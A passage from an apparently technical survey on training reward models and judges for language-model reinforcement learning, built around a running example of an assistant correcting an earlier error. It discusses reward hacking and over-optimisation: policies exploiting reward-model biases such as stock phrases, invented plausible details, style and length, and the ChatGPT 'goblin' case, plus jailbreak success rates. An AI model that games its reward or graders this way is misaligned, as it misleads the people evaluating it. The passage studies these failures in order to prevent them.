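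In 552 of the 1,625 pairs, people preferred the description by the model that usually lost. Trained judges chose the usual winner's description in 63% to 80% of these cases. Restricting the comparison to descriptions of similar length made little difference. When Yang and colleagues trained a reward model whose main score could not correlate with a description's length or with how often the model that wrote it usually won, its accuracy fell almost to chance. They note that this correction may also remove real differences in quality, since better models write better descriptions.

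*IsoVRBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in datasets of people's preferences between generated videos, where knowing which two generators made the videos was enough to predict 74.1% to 78.2% of the choices. In both cases, people assigned the labels by comparing the two items. In teacher-student pairs, the source alone determines the label, which *DCRM* (2025) calls "different source, fixed preference", so a reward model can label every pair correctly just by identifying the source.

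Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested what such pairs do to a policy. They used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, with pairs built from the same 10,000 prompts in several ways. They then tried 100 harmful requests on each model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, so lower is better:

| Model | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | Best and worst answers from 11 models | Best and worst of the model's own answers |
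|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the preferred and rejected answers nearly perfectly. General abilities hardly differed between the methods.

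A reward model picked the best and worst answers for the second and third columns, but nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer in the first column was safer than the one it was paired with. Comparing the second and third columns therefore isolates the effect of the answers' source better. The model's own answers still do better in that comparison, but for three of the six models the difference is only two or three attacks in a hundred.

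Matching surface features did not solve the problem. When the preferred answers came from an existing dataset and the rejected ones from the model, attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after Wang and colleagues matched the answers' average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% after they matched relevance.

### Pairs that do not reveal their source

The best remedy is to ensure that a response's source doesn't predict its label. If the preferred and rejected responses come from the same model under different instructions, as in RLCD, the second term of the formula disappears. If developers need a stronger model to demonstrate the behaviour, they can also collect its responses without the behaviour and use them as rejected examples. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing each combination of sources so that each source supplies the preferred response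 equally often. For a rare behaviour, developers could produce the policy's half of the preferred responses by editing its rollouts to add the behaviour.

Choosing the best of the policy's own answers worked well in *More is Less*, but it is a poor way to find examples of a rare behaviour. At a base rate of 0.5%, developers would need about 200 samples on average for each correction.

Minimal edits, such as CLAIR's, leave the rest of the response almost unchanged, but the editing model leaves traces, and a reward model may learn to recognise edited text. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) avoids this by rewriting every response twice, once to include a feature and once to exclude it, and comparing the two rewrites. It also uses rewriting models from three different companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from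 one editor's style.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that DPO gave poor results when the two responses in a pair differed only slightly in reward, which suggests some caution about pairs that are too similar. Those differences were in overall quality, so the finding may not apply to pairs made by editing a response to add a clearly recognisable behaviour.

A more important drawback of edits for rare behaviours is that clean ones leave out the instructed model's failures, which provided a useful ranking of the letters that lacked a correction. Developers could restore that ranking by editing one letter in stages, so that it repeats 47, then silently uses 48, then mentions the change, then admits the error. They would then pair each version with the next. Somebody must still decide the ranking, as with partial credit in a rubric.

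Even balanced pairs may not remove every preference for a source. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, or from its relatives, regardless of their preference data. A simple check is to compare the reward model's scores for teacher letters that lack the correction with its scores for policy letters to which an editor has added it. If the teacher's letters score higher, the reward model has learned to reward something other than the correction.

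### Errors at the top of the scale

A reward model can also fail when both responses in every pair come from the same source. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most harm.

Their argument starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that both the true reward and the reward model's score are evenly spread between 0 and 1 over the starting policy's responses, and that $t(u)$ is the true reward of a response with score $u$. The average true reward after training is then

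$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of scores accounts for 63% of the weight in this average, and the bottom half for less than 1%. The policy moves equally far from its starting point whether or not the ranking is right. If the top of the ranking is reversed, training can look successful at first and then deteriorate as the policy moves further. If only the top tenth is ranked correctly, the result soon comes close to the optimum.

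The policy rarely produces the best responses itself, so one option is to take them from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. For each question, they sampled two answers from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or two from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs.

GPT-4.1 also used strong answers to write rubrics. It wrote a first rubric from the question alone, then added or changed criteria to distinguish between two strong answers. In the longer version, it repeated this revision with the two answers that scored highest under the latest rubric.

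In one example, two answers about a dangerous blood clot both scored 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric required the answer to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one did. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

After GRPO with each reward, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The researchers also measured scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians:

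| Reward used for training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Reward model, pairs from the policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, pairs from Gemini | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one strong pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four strong pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
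| Rubric refined with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The reward model trained only on Gemini's answers did worse than the one trained on the policy's own. Adding Gemini's answers to the policy's raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which suggests that the policy had learned to produce answers that GPT-4.1 preferred without giving better medical advice. The rubrics improved both measures. In longer runs, policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline.

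Refinement also improved the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong responses, from 40.3% with the first rubric to 49.2% with four strong pairs. Ties counted as errors, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper doesn't give these figures for the learned reward models, so it does not show directly that they failed at the top of the scale.

This is strong evidence that rubrics can make better use of a few thousand strong answers than a learned reward model can. But the two methods had different resources. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and had to judge medical content by itself. The rubrics contained information from GPT-4.1 about each question, often including the diagnosis, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the answers against them. GPT-4.1 also supplied the training labels and the final verdicts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other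 researchers have trained good reward models on responses from other models, with up to 20 million examples.

### Whether the result carries over to rare behaviours

The theory about the final stages of training applies even more strongly to a rare behaviour. Suppose the reward model gives a vague apology the same score as a real correction. Training under a KL penalty preserves the ratio between the probabilities of responses with equal scores. If 4% of letters initially contain a vague apology and 0.5% contain a correction, vague apologies will still make up 89% of these two groups when training ends, however common the two have become. A reward model therefore needs to distinguish the behaviour very accurately from more common imitations of it.

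The theory describes only the end result of training. The lower part of the ranking has almost no weight in that result, but nearly all the rollouts are there when training starts. In the simplified model, most early progress comes from groups without a correction, and a reward model that got only the top of the ranking right would give those groups no useful signal.

The refined rubrics have the same limitation. The instructions for writing them suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria, so even a mediocre answer earns some credit. If GPT-4.1 compared two excellent letters to the landlord, both would probably admit the error, so the new criteria might be about how clearly they admit it. All eight letters in a typical group would fail those criteria.

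Developers could instead refine the rubric with pairs of rollouts that both lack the behaviour. In the medical experiment, refining with a pair of weaker answers, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, raised accuracy on weak responses to 67.9%, compared with 66.7% for a pair of strong answers. With 1,000 prompts, this difference is too small to be strong evidence, but it is consistent with criteria working best on responses like the ones they came from.

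*Chasing the Tail* shows that a reward model needs pairs that resemble the policy's own responses, and that a detailed rubric is a better guide than a small reward model once the policy produces good examples. It does not establish which to use for rare behaviours. Developers could use a contrastive score early in training and a rubric later, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

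### Hidden biases and over-optimisation

Even a good reward model has biases that nobody intended. Wang and colleagues searched for them in Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. One language model looked at responses and their scores and suggested features that might be raising the scores. Other models rewrote responses with and without each feature, and the average difference in score measured the bias:

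$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_{A=1})-R(x,y_{A=0})\big]$$

Here $A$ is the feature, and $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are the rewrites with and without it. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored the rewrite with it higher but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred the one without it. The search then varied the most promising features and tested them again.

Ten of the 17 features that reached the final test were statistically significant. When users asked about politics, for instance, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. When users asked about invented events, adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 15.6% of the time. Biases can also depend on the topic. The reward model favoured lists when users asked for instructions on everyday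 tasks but not in a broad mixture of prompts, so an audit should use the prompts that will appear in training.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) presents ARGO, a method that trains a language model to write rubrics. Another model uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and the rubric earns more reward the more closely the results match the reward model's preferences. The best rubric is then a readable summary of what the reward model values.

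The rubric for a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences ranked concrete results above accuracy and rewarded them "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also rewarded a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. A separate reward model for web pages scored an attractive page with broken buttons higher than a plainer one.

ARGO's rubrics matched the first reward model's choices on about 76% of new pairs, leaving roughly a quarter unexplained. A single rubric for a whole domain is also likely to miss biases that affect only a few topics.

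Like a judge's systematic errors, such biases do more damage when the target behaviour is rare. In the model with separate parameters for using the right number, mentioning the change and admitting the error, the initial push on these parameters is 0.20, 0.046 and 0.023 if the reward is the ideal score minus its average. If the reward model also adds half a point for a stock phrase that appears in 30% of letters, the initial push towards the phrase is 0.105, over four times the push towards admitting the error. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would use the phrase in more than 98% of letters.

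In over-optimisation, the policy keeps raising its score in such ways while its real quality declines, much as policies exploit rubrics. The reward model also becomes less reliable as training continues, because the policy's responses drift away from those in the original pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals during training, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chat. However, the method requires the probability of each example under the model that wrote it, which developers cannot calculate for text from an editor or from a teacher that supplies only text. Reweighting also cannot help with responses that the original data never included.

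Collecting fresh pairs from the current policy avoids both problems. When the behaviour is rare, most pairs would contain two rollouts that lack it, and people or a strong judge would say which comes closer. Editing some rollouts to include the behaviour would keep examples of it in the training data. The main drawback is that new pairs need labelling as the policy changes.

Developers can also look for a reward model's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to guide the writing of responses that it will misjudge. A model that writes bad responses picks, from its most likely next tokens, those that raise the reward model's score, and a model that writes good responses picks those that lower it. The researchers then add the responses that fool the reward model to its training data with the correct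 labels. Doing this for only 5% of the original pairs made the reward model more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, while it remained about as accurate on ordinary pairs.

In reinforcement learning, bad responses with high scores matter most because a policy will exploit them. The method was no better than simpler alternatives at finding these responses, but it was clearly better at finding good responses with low scores.

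Other methods target known shortcuts. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response in neutral language and measures how much its lead over the rejected one changes. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains reward models to rely less on features such as length, vocabulary and sycophancy. Developers have to choose these features to suit the behaviour they want to train. Removing sycophancy as a shortcut, for example, would work against training a sycophantic character.

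### When the behaviour spreads too far

Every conversation in the running example contains an earlier mistake, so the reward model can do well on every pair by scoring any admission of error highly. The trained assistant may then apologise for mistakes it never made.

A model that also shows the behaviour in the wrong situations can do more harm than good if the right situation is uncommon in real use. Suppose 2% of real conversations contain an earlier mistake by the assistant, and the assistant admits an error in 93% of those and in 30% of the others. About 94% of its admissions would then be false.

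The Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so pairs from one kind of situation provide no direct evidence about another. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that the best amount of a quality often depends on the task; summaries, for example, should be more concise than stories. They also show that no dataset can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, as an admission and a real error do here.

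OpenAI had a problem of this kind when its training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors involving creatures, according to its post *Where the goblins came from*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that an audit found the reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other responses.

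The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did, yet a third of all mentions came from responses without that personality. OpenAI eventually withdrew the personality and removed the reward. Whatever form that reward took, the case shows that limiting a reward to the right situation does not guarantee that the behaviour will stay there.

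Developers therefore also need examples of when to withhold the behaviour. In the running example, they could add conversations in which the earlier count was correct, with a plain letter as the preferred response and an apology for an imaginary error as the rejected one. If the preferred response admits an error in a share $s$ of all pairs, a reward model that ignores the conversation learns to add $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ points for an admission. This is 2.2 points when $s$ is 90% and zero when $s$ is 50%. With an even split, the reward model can predict the labels only by using the conversation.

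Adding such conversations to the reinforcement learning prompts, as recommended earlier, will have little effect at first because the policy rarely invents errors. But if false admissions reach 10% of responses, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one, and an accurate reward model can then discourage them. Rarity is a less serious problem here than when rewarding good behaviour, because a false admission that almost never occurs does little harm.

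### Tracking the behaviour with a separate judge

A rising score from the reward model could mean that the policy is learning the behaviour, a stock phrase or the teacher's style. To tell these apart, developers need an independent judge to measure how often the behaviour occurs. A yes/no judge is suitable because ties do not matter when its verdicts are used only for measurement.

Suppose developers use the judge described earlier, which detects 95% of corrections and wrongly flags 2% of other letters. It would flag about 25 of every 1,000 letters at a base rate of 0.5%, and about 67 at 5%. If $p$ is the true rate, the expected share of flagged letters is $0.02+0.93p$, so developers can estimate $p$ by subtracting 0.02 from the observed share and dividing by 0.93. They should occasionally recheck the error rates by hand, because the policy may start to write letters that fool this judge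 too.

The judge should measure the rate of the behaviour separately in conversations with and without an earlier mistake. If both rates rise, that would indicate overshoot. If the reward keeps rising but neither rate changes, training is reinforcing something else, and developers should inspect the highest-scoring rollouts.

The judge also needs to be independent of the source of the training labels. In the medical experiment, GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs and also judged the reward model trained on both kinds of pair to be an improvement. Only HealthBench showed that the answers had not improved.

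## Comparing rollouts with each other without training a reward model

Developers who have no contrasting pairs to train on can use an LLM judge to compare the rollouts in a group with one another. Each rollout's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This takes more judge calls than scoring each rollout once, but the judge only has to decide which of two responses is closer to the target behaviour. The judge may be able to do this even when neither response shows the behaviour.

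### Win rates as rewards

A group of eight rollouts contains $8\times7/2=28$ pairs. For each pair in the running example, the judge reads the conversation and two letters and decides which letter comes closer to telling the user that the earlier count was wrong. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the reward of rollout $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\mathbf{1}[i\text{ beats }j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[i\text{ ties with }j]\Big)$$

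None of the eight letters in the earlier group contained a correction, and the yes/no judge gave them all zero. When the letters are compared with each other, the one that mentions the new number beats the other seven and gets a reward of 1. The letter that silently uses 48 beats six and gets 0.86. The six letters that repeat 47 tie with one another and get 0.36 each. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 2.00, 1.43 and −0.57, so the group now has a gradient.

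The contrastive reward model ranked the letters in the same order, with advantages of 2.33, 0.90 and −0.54. Win rates record only which letter won, so they don't show how far apart the letters were.

If developers ask the judge only which letter is better, it will mostly compare tone and clarity, and the correction will matter as little as it did in the ten-item rubric. The instructions should also specify how to rank a letter that silently uses 48 against one that repeats 47, or the judge will use its own criterion.

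### Real differences, ties and style

The calculation assumed a judge that declares a tie whenever two letters do not differ in the relevant respect. Some methods, such as *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead make the judge name a winner in every comparison of two rollouts. A judge forced to choose between two letters that both repeat 47 may well pick the warmer or longer one.

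The next table shows what happens if such a judge still recognises the two best letters but ranks the other six by style:

| Letter | Advantage if the judge can declare ties | Advantage if style breaks the ties |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the new number but not the error | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| Uses 48 without comment | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| Repeats 47 (six letters) | −0.57 each | 0.65, 0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09, −1.53 |

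Two letters that repeat the wrong number now have positive advantages because of their style.

In about 17% of groups, all eight letters repeat 47. If the judge declares them tied, every advantage is zero, which is right if the letters are equally far from a correction. A judge that must pick a winner in every comparison still ranks all eight, and GRPO then assigns advantages from 1.53 down to −1.53, as it would if the ranking reflected real progress.

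Forced choices also reduce the advantage a success receives. If one letter contains the correction and the other seven repeat 47, the corrected letter's advantage is 2.65 when the seven tie, as they would with a perfect yes/no judge. When the judge ranks the seven by style, the corrected letter gets only 1.53 and the runner-up gets 1.09. Developers could restore most of the lost advantage by adding 1 to the reward of any letter that a separate yes/no check accepts. The corrected letter would then get 2.35 and the runner-up 0.40, but any letter the check wrongly accepted would get the same bonus.

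The spread of the win rates before normalisation gives some indication of noise. If the judge chose at random for every pair, the win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ranking. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discards this information by converting the results to evenly spaced ranks, so the rewards always have the full spread. A consistent preference for long letters would also produce a standard deviation of 0.33, so the win rates alone cannot distinguish it from a preference for honesty. To tell the two apart, developers could test the judge on pairs that differ only in style, which it should judge as ties, and on pairs of failures that people have already ranked.

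### Position bias

LLM judges sometimes favour a response for its position in the prompt. Showing every pair in both orders raises the number of judge calls from 28 to 56. ArenaRL adds each response's scores from the two orders, so a constant bonus for the first position cancels out. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule when testing its judge: a preference counts only if both orders agree, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

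The stricter rule suits rare behaviours. When two letters both repeat 47 and the judge chooses by position, its two verdicts contradict each other and the pair becomes a tie. The rule does not correct for a preference about style, because a judge that favours warm letters will choose the warmer one in either order.

### Cycles

Pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent even without position bias. Letter A may beat B because A is more open about the number, B may beat C because B is clearer, and C may beat A because C is more polite. No set of scores can reproduce all three results.

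If the three letters do equally well against the rest of the group, their win rates are equal and the cycle has the same effect as a three-way tie. Cycles affect knockout tournaments more. If only these three letters competed, the one that sat out the first match would always win.

Developers can count cycles without any more judging. If there are no ties and rollout $i$ has $w_i$ wins, the number of cyclic triples among eight rollouts is

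$$56-\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

A consistent ranking gives zero, and coin tosses give 14 on average.

Cycles can also affect training. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that the win rates in a group add up to a constant, so one rollout's win rate can rise only if others fall. They show that the expected update from such comparisons is not, in general, the gradient of any objective, although training would raise the expected score as usual if each comparison measured the difference between two fixed scores. With a cycle, the policy could move from A to C, then to B and back to A, each beating the one before.

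The constant sum also makes the reward curve useless for tracking progress, since the average win rate is 0.5 at every step. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on separate evaluations. To track a rare behaviour, developers would need the independent yes/no judge described earlier.

### Training with pairwise judges

Some evidence suggests that comparisons give a steadier signal, though a steadier signal can still be consistently wrong. *ArenaRL* found that, for one example query, the random variation in a pointwise judge's scores was about as large as the differences between rollouts. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) repeated its judging of the same responses and found that the variance of a response's reward was 0.016 when the judge ranked them together and 0.026 when it scored each alone.

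Part of the benefit of comparing rollouts may come simply from using win rates as rewards. In an image-generation experiment, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) kept a pointwise reward model but converted its scores into win rates. This substantially reduced a drift towards dark images that training on the raw scores had caused. The conversion cannot break ties, because rollouts with equal scores get equal win rates.

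Three papers trained policies with both kinds of judging:

| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Pointwise judging | Comparative judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, wins against reference answers | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Long-form writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Research reports, score after one pass through the data | 32.1 | 42.8 | 46.3 |
| Research reports, score after two passes | 32.1 | 50.7 | 50.6 |
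| Five general benchmarks, average | – | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The travel and writing results come from ArenaRL, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with groups of 16. It compared each rollout with one produced by always choosing the most probable token, then used the results to seed a knockout tournament. In a test with groups of eight, this needed 14 pairings and led to a win rate of 32.5%, while comparing all 28 possible pairs led to 32.9%.

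The travel result probably overstates the advantage of comparing rollouts. ArenaRL's judge received the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the pointwise judge received only the answer. The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two judges in the evaluation.

Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for the research reports, changing only how verdicts were converted into rewards. Every run used the same 7-billion-parameter policy, data and judge, with groups of eight rollouts. Comparing all 28 pairs in each group beat all five pointwise methods after one pass through the data. After two passes, the best pointwise method, GDPO, had caught up, while the other four scored between 32.1 and 41.2. GDPO normalises the scores for each rubric criterion separately before combining them. This could also help with a rare behaviour, because variation in the other criteria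 would no longer shrink the reward for a lone success on one.

The paper's own tournaments did better still, with a best score of 55.1 after two passes. But the lowest of the ten versions scored 46.0, and more rounds of comparison did not reliably help, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the final reports.

The last row of the table is from Jia and colleagues, who used the same general principles for both kinds of judging. A conventional reward model reached 68.4. About half of pairwise judging's gain over pointwise judging came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2.

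One ArenaRL run comes closer to the problem of rare behaviours. It skipped the initial imitation stage and trained Qwen3-8B directly on travel planning. The model's score on one type of request rose from 0 to 71% by step 160, so comparisons evidently distinguished useful attempts even though none of the early answers was good enough to score. But the paper does not report a pointwise run from the same start, and a bad travel plan can be improved in many small ways. None of these experiments targeted a specific behaviour that nearly all the rollouts lacked.

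### Turning comparisons into written criteria

Comparisons can also produce criteria for a rubric, which a pointwise judge then applies to every rollout. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this during training, so that the rubric can cover new strengths and errors as they appear in the policy's answers.

OnlineRubrics starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At every step, it takes eight responses from the current policy and eight from a control model, which is either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, compares them in eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are removed. GPT-4.1-mini then marks each rollout yes or no on the old and new criteria,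 and GRPO uses the weighted total as the reward.

The researchers give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that $g_U$ is the gradient with a complete rubric, $g_R$ the gradient with the current one, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Finding missing criteria therefore lowers the upper bound on the error, but this bound is very loose for a rare behaviour. The criterion for the correction contributes only its weight times the small gradient $\nabla_\theta p$, so adding it changes little.

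They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with several rewards. The rubric scores below use new prompts and only human-written criteria:

| Reward used for training | Rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Judge's overall rating (Likert scale) | 58.8 | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
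| Fixed rubric written by a model | 58.8 | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
| Fixed rubric written by people | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human rubric plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human rubric plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, control from before training | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, control from the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

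OnlineRubrics beat both the Likert judge and the fixed rubrics on every measure. On 1,864 expert science and mathematics prompts, the rubric score was 36.7 with the Likert judge, 39.2 with the human rubric and 41.5 with the better version of OnlineRubrics. The AlpacaEval gains are much smaller after adjusting for length, so some of the improvement probably came from longer answers. The evidence for comparing pairs instead of reading single responses comes mostly from the two public benchmarks, because the rubric scores hardly differ between the two approaches.

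OnlineRubrics can only discover what the responses contain, because o3-mini is instructed not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge. In the running example, assuming that both models behave like the starting policy, only about 8% of prompts would yield a pair in which only one letter has the correction. About 27% would yield a pair in which only one letter mentions the change, and 95% would yield a pair in which only one uses 48. The method would therefore soon propose rewarding the right number, which also rewards silent fixes, but would seldom propose rewarding the admission.

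If the control responses came from an assistant instructed to admit mistakes, that would solve the problem of discovering the new criterion, but few groups would contain a rollout that meets it. It would probably help more to compare two rollouts that both lack the correction, as suggested earlier for refined rubrics, and ask what brings one of them closer to correcting the mistake.

### Criteria from existing preferences

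Other methods train a model to write criteria before training the policy. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a prompt with preferred and rejected responses, and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. These include hard rules from the prompt, such as a length limit, and broader principles, such as sound reasoning. They keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the response that was originally preferred. They then train one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to judge pairs of responses using those rubrics.

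These 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 on a set of preference-judgement tests, compared with 57.7 for the same base model without the training. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy on their preferences with DPO raised its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 77.3 to 79.5. The version trained with the Skywork reward model scored 76.0. The researchers tested their rubrics mainly in this kind of offline training, not on fresh rollouts.

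*CDRRM* (2026) first makes a structured profile of each response, then prompts a model to write a short rubric that explains the difference between the profiles. It discards rubrics that fail to reproduce the preference.

Both methods could learn to generate criteria that require a correction if their training pairs contained corrections, however rarely the policy makes them. But checking the criteria against the original preference can still let irrelevant ones through. If every preferred letter came from a teacher with a distinctive style, a criterion about that style would pass. Developers can read the criteria and delete that one, which is harder to do with a reward model's weights. The criteria may also become outdated as the policy improves. *Rubricon* (2026) notes that much of the literature does not test how well generated rubrics score responses from stronger future models.

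Open Rubric System writes new criteria for every comparison. A general guide sets out which principles matter, and the judge lists the differences between two responses before choosing weighted criteria. The judge then scores each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program averages the scores. On RewardBench 2, the full system was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the list of differences and 86.2% when it wrote the criteria without seeing the responses.

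During reinforcement learning, the system compares each rollout with a single anchor response instead of with all the other rollouts. Rewards can then differ even when no rollout in the group succeeds. If the anchor repeats 47, a letter that uses 48 without comment might score 1, and one that mentions the new number might score 2. Unlike a win rate, the score can reflect the size of the difference. However, the criteria change from pair to pair, so two rollouts with equal scores may not have made equal progress. When both letters repeat 47, style may be the only difference left to write criteria about, and the guide would need to include an instruction to score stylistic differences as zero.

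## Making the behaviour appear in the samples

Developers can also keep their rubric or judge and change what the policy samples. If they raise the behaviour's base rate from 0.5% to 20%, the share of groups of eight samples with no success falls from about 96% to 17%, and the factor $p$ in the expected gradient becomes 40 times as large. An imperfect judge's positive marks also become much more reliable, as calculated earlier.

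The policy needs help to reach such a rate, and it must eventually show the behaviour without that help. The main methods work as follows:

| Method | What the program samples | What the grader sees | Which tokens the update trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Ordinary rollouts, until a group contains both successes and failures | Every rollout | All tokens in the mixed groups |
| Warm start | Nothing; demonstrations come from elsewhere | The demonstrations, if developers want to filter them | All tokens of the demonstrations |
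| Prefix | Continuations of a partly written good response | Prefix and continuation together | The continuation only |
| Instructed sampling | Responses to the prompt plus an instruction that elicits the behaviour | The response | All tokens of the response, with the instruction removed from the prompt |

### Larger groups and resampling

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, draws more prompts than it needs and discards every group whose rewards are all equal, so each update contains more useful data. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, points out that this cannot supply a success where the policy has none. It also takes many extra rollouts when successes are rare. In the running example, filling a batch with 256 mixed groups would take about 6,500 groups, or 52,000 rollouts, 25 times as many as the batch contains.

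A success takes 200 rollouts on average, whatever the group size. A group would need 139 rollouts to have an even chance of containing at least one success.

Resampling also concentrates training on prompts where the behaviour is already fairly common. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* suggests that this can do harm. On one mathematics dataset, Qwen3-4B failed to solve more than half of the problems in 32 attempts each. During a typical training run, the share of problems that the policy failed to solve in 16 attempts fell and then rose. After about step 150, the policy could no longer solve some problems it had solved before training. The researchers attribute this to interference between prompts. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so updates that narrow its answers to easy problems can also narrow its attempts at hard ones.

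Resampled rollouts come from the ordinary policy, so there is no help to withdraw afterwards.

### A short warm start

A warm start is a brief phase of imitation before reinforcement learning. It works even if the policy never produces the behaviour, and the gain can last and grow after imitation ends, as it did in the film-quotation experiment.

For the letter to the landlord, developers could get demonstrations from the assistant itself by telling it to point out earlier mistakes. If 93% of these instructed letters contain the correction, as assumed earlier, about 99.8% of the letters that the imperfect judge accepts would contain it.

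The warm start should stop well before the policy imitates perfectly. If it raised the base rate to 93%, all eight letters would contain the correction in 56% of groups, and those groups would be empty again. Beliaev warns that warm starts can also make the policy's responses less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to compare.

Demonstrations can also be too unlike the policy's own writing. In *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems*, fine-tuning on written solutions reduced the variety of the model's answers to hard problems without much improving its success rate. The model reaches its answers through long passages of reasoning, so the concise solutions that people write taught it to skip steps it needed. This mismatch should matter less for a short letter, but it is a reason to prefer demonstrations that the policy wrote under an instruction, or rollouts that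 an editor changed slightly.

### Starting from part of a successful response

Another way to raise the success rate is to give the policy the beginning of a good response and let it write the rest. Training then reinforces continuations that the policy sampled, so the policy never has to imitate the supplied text.

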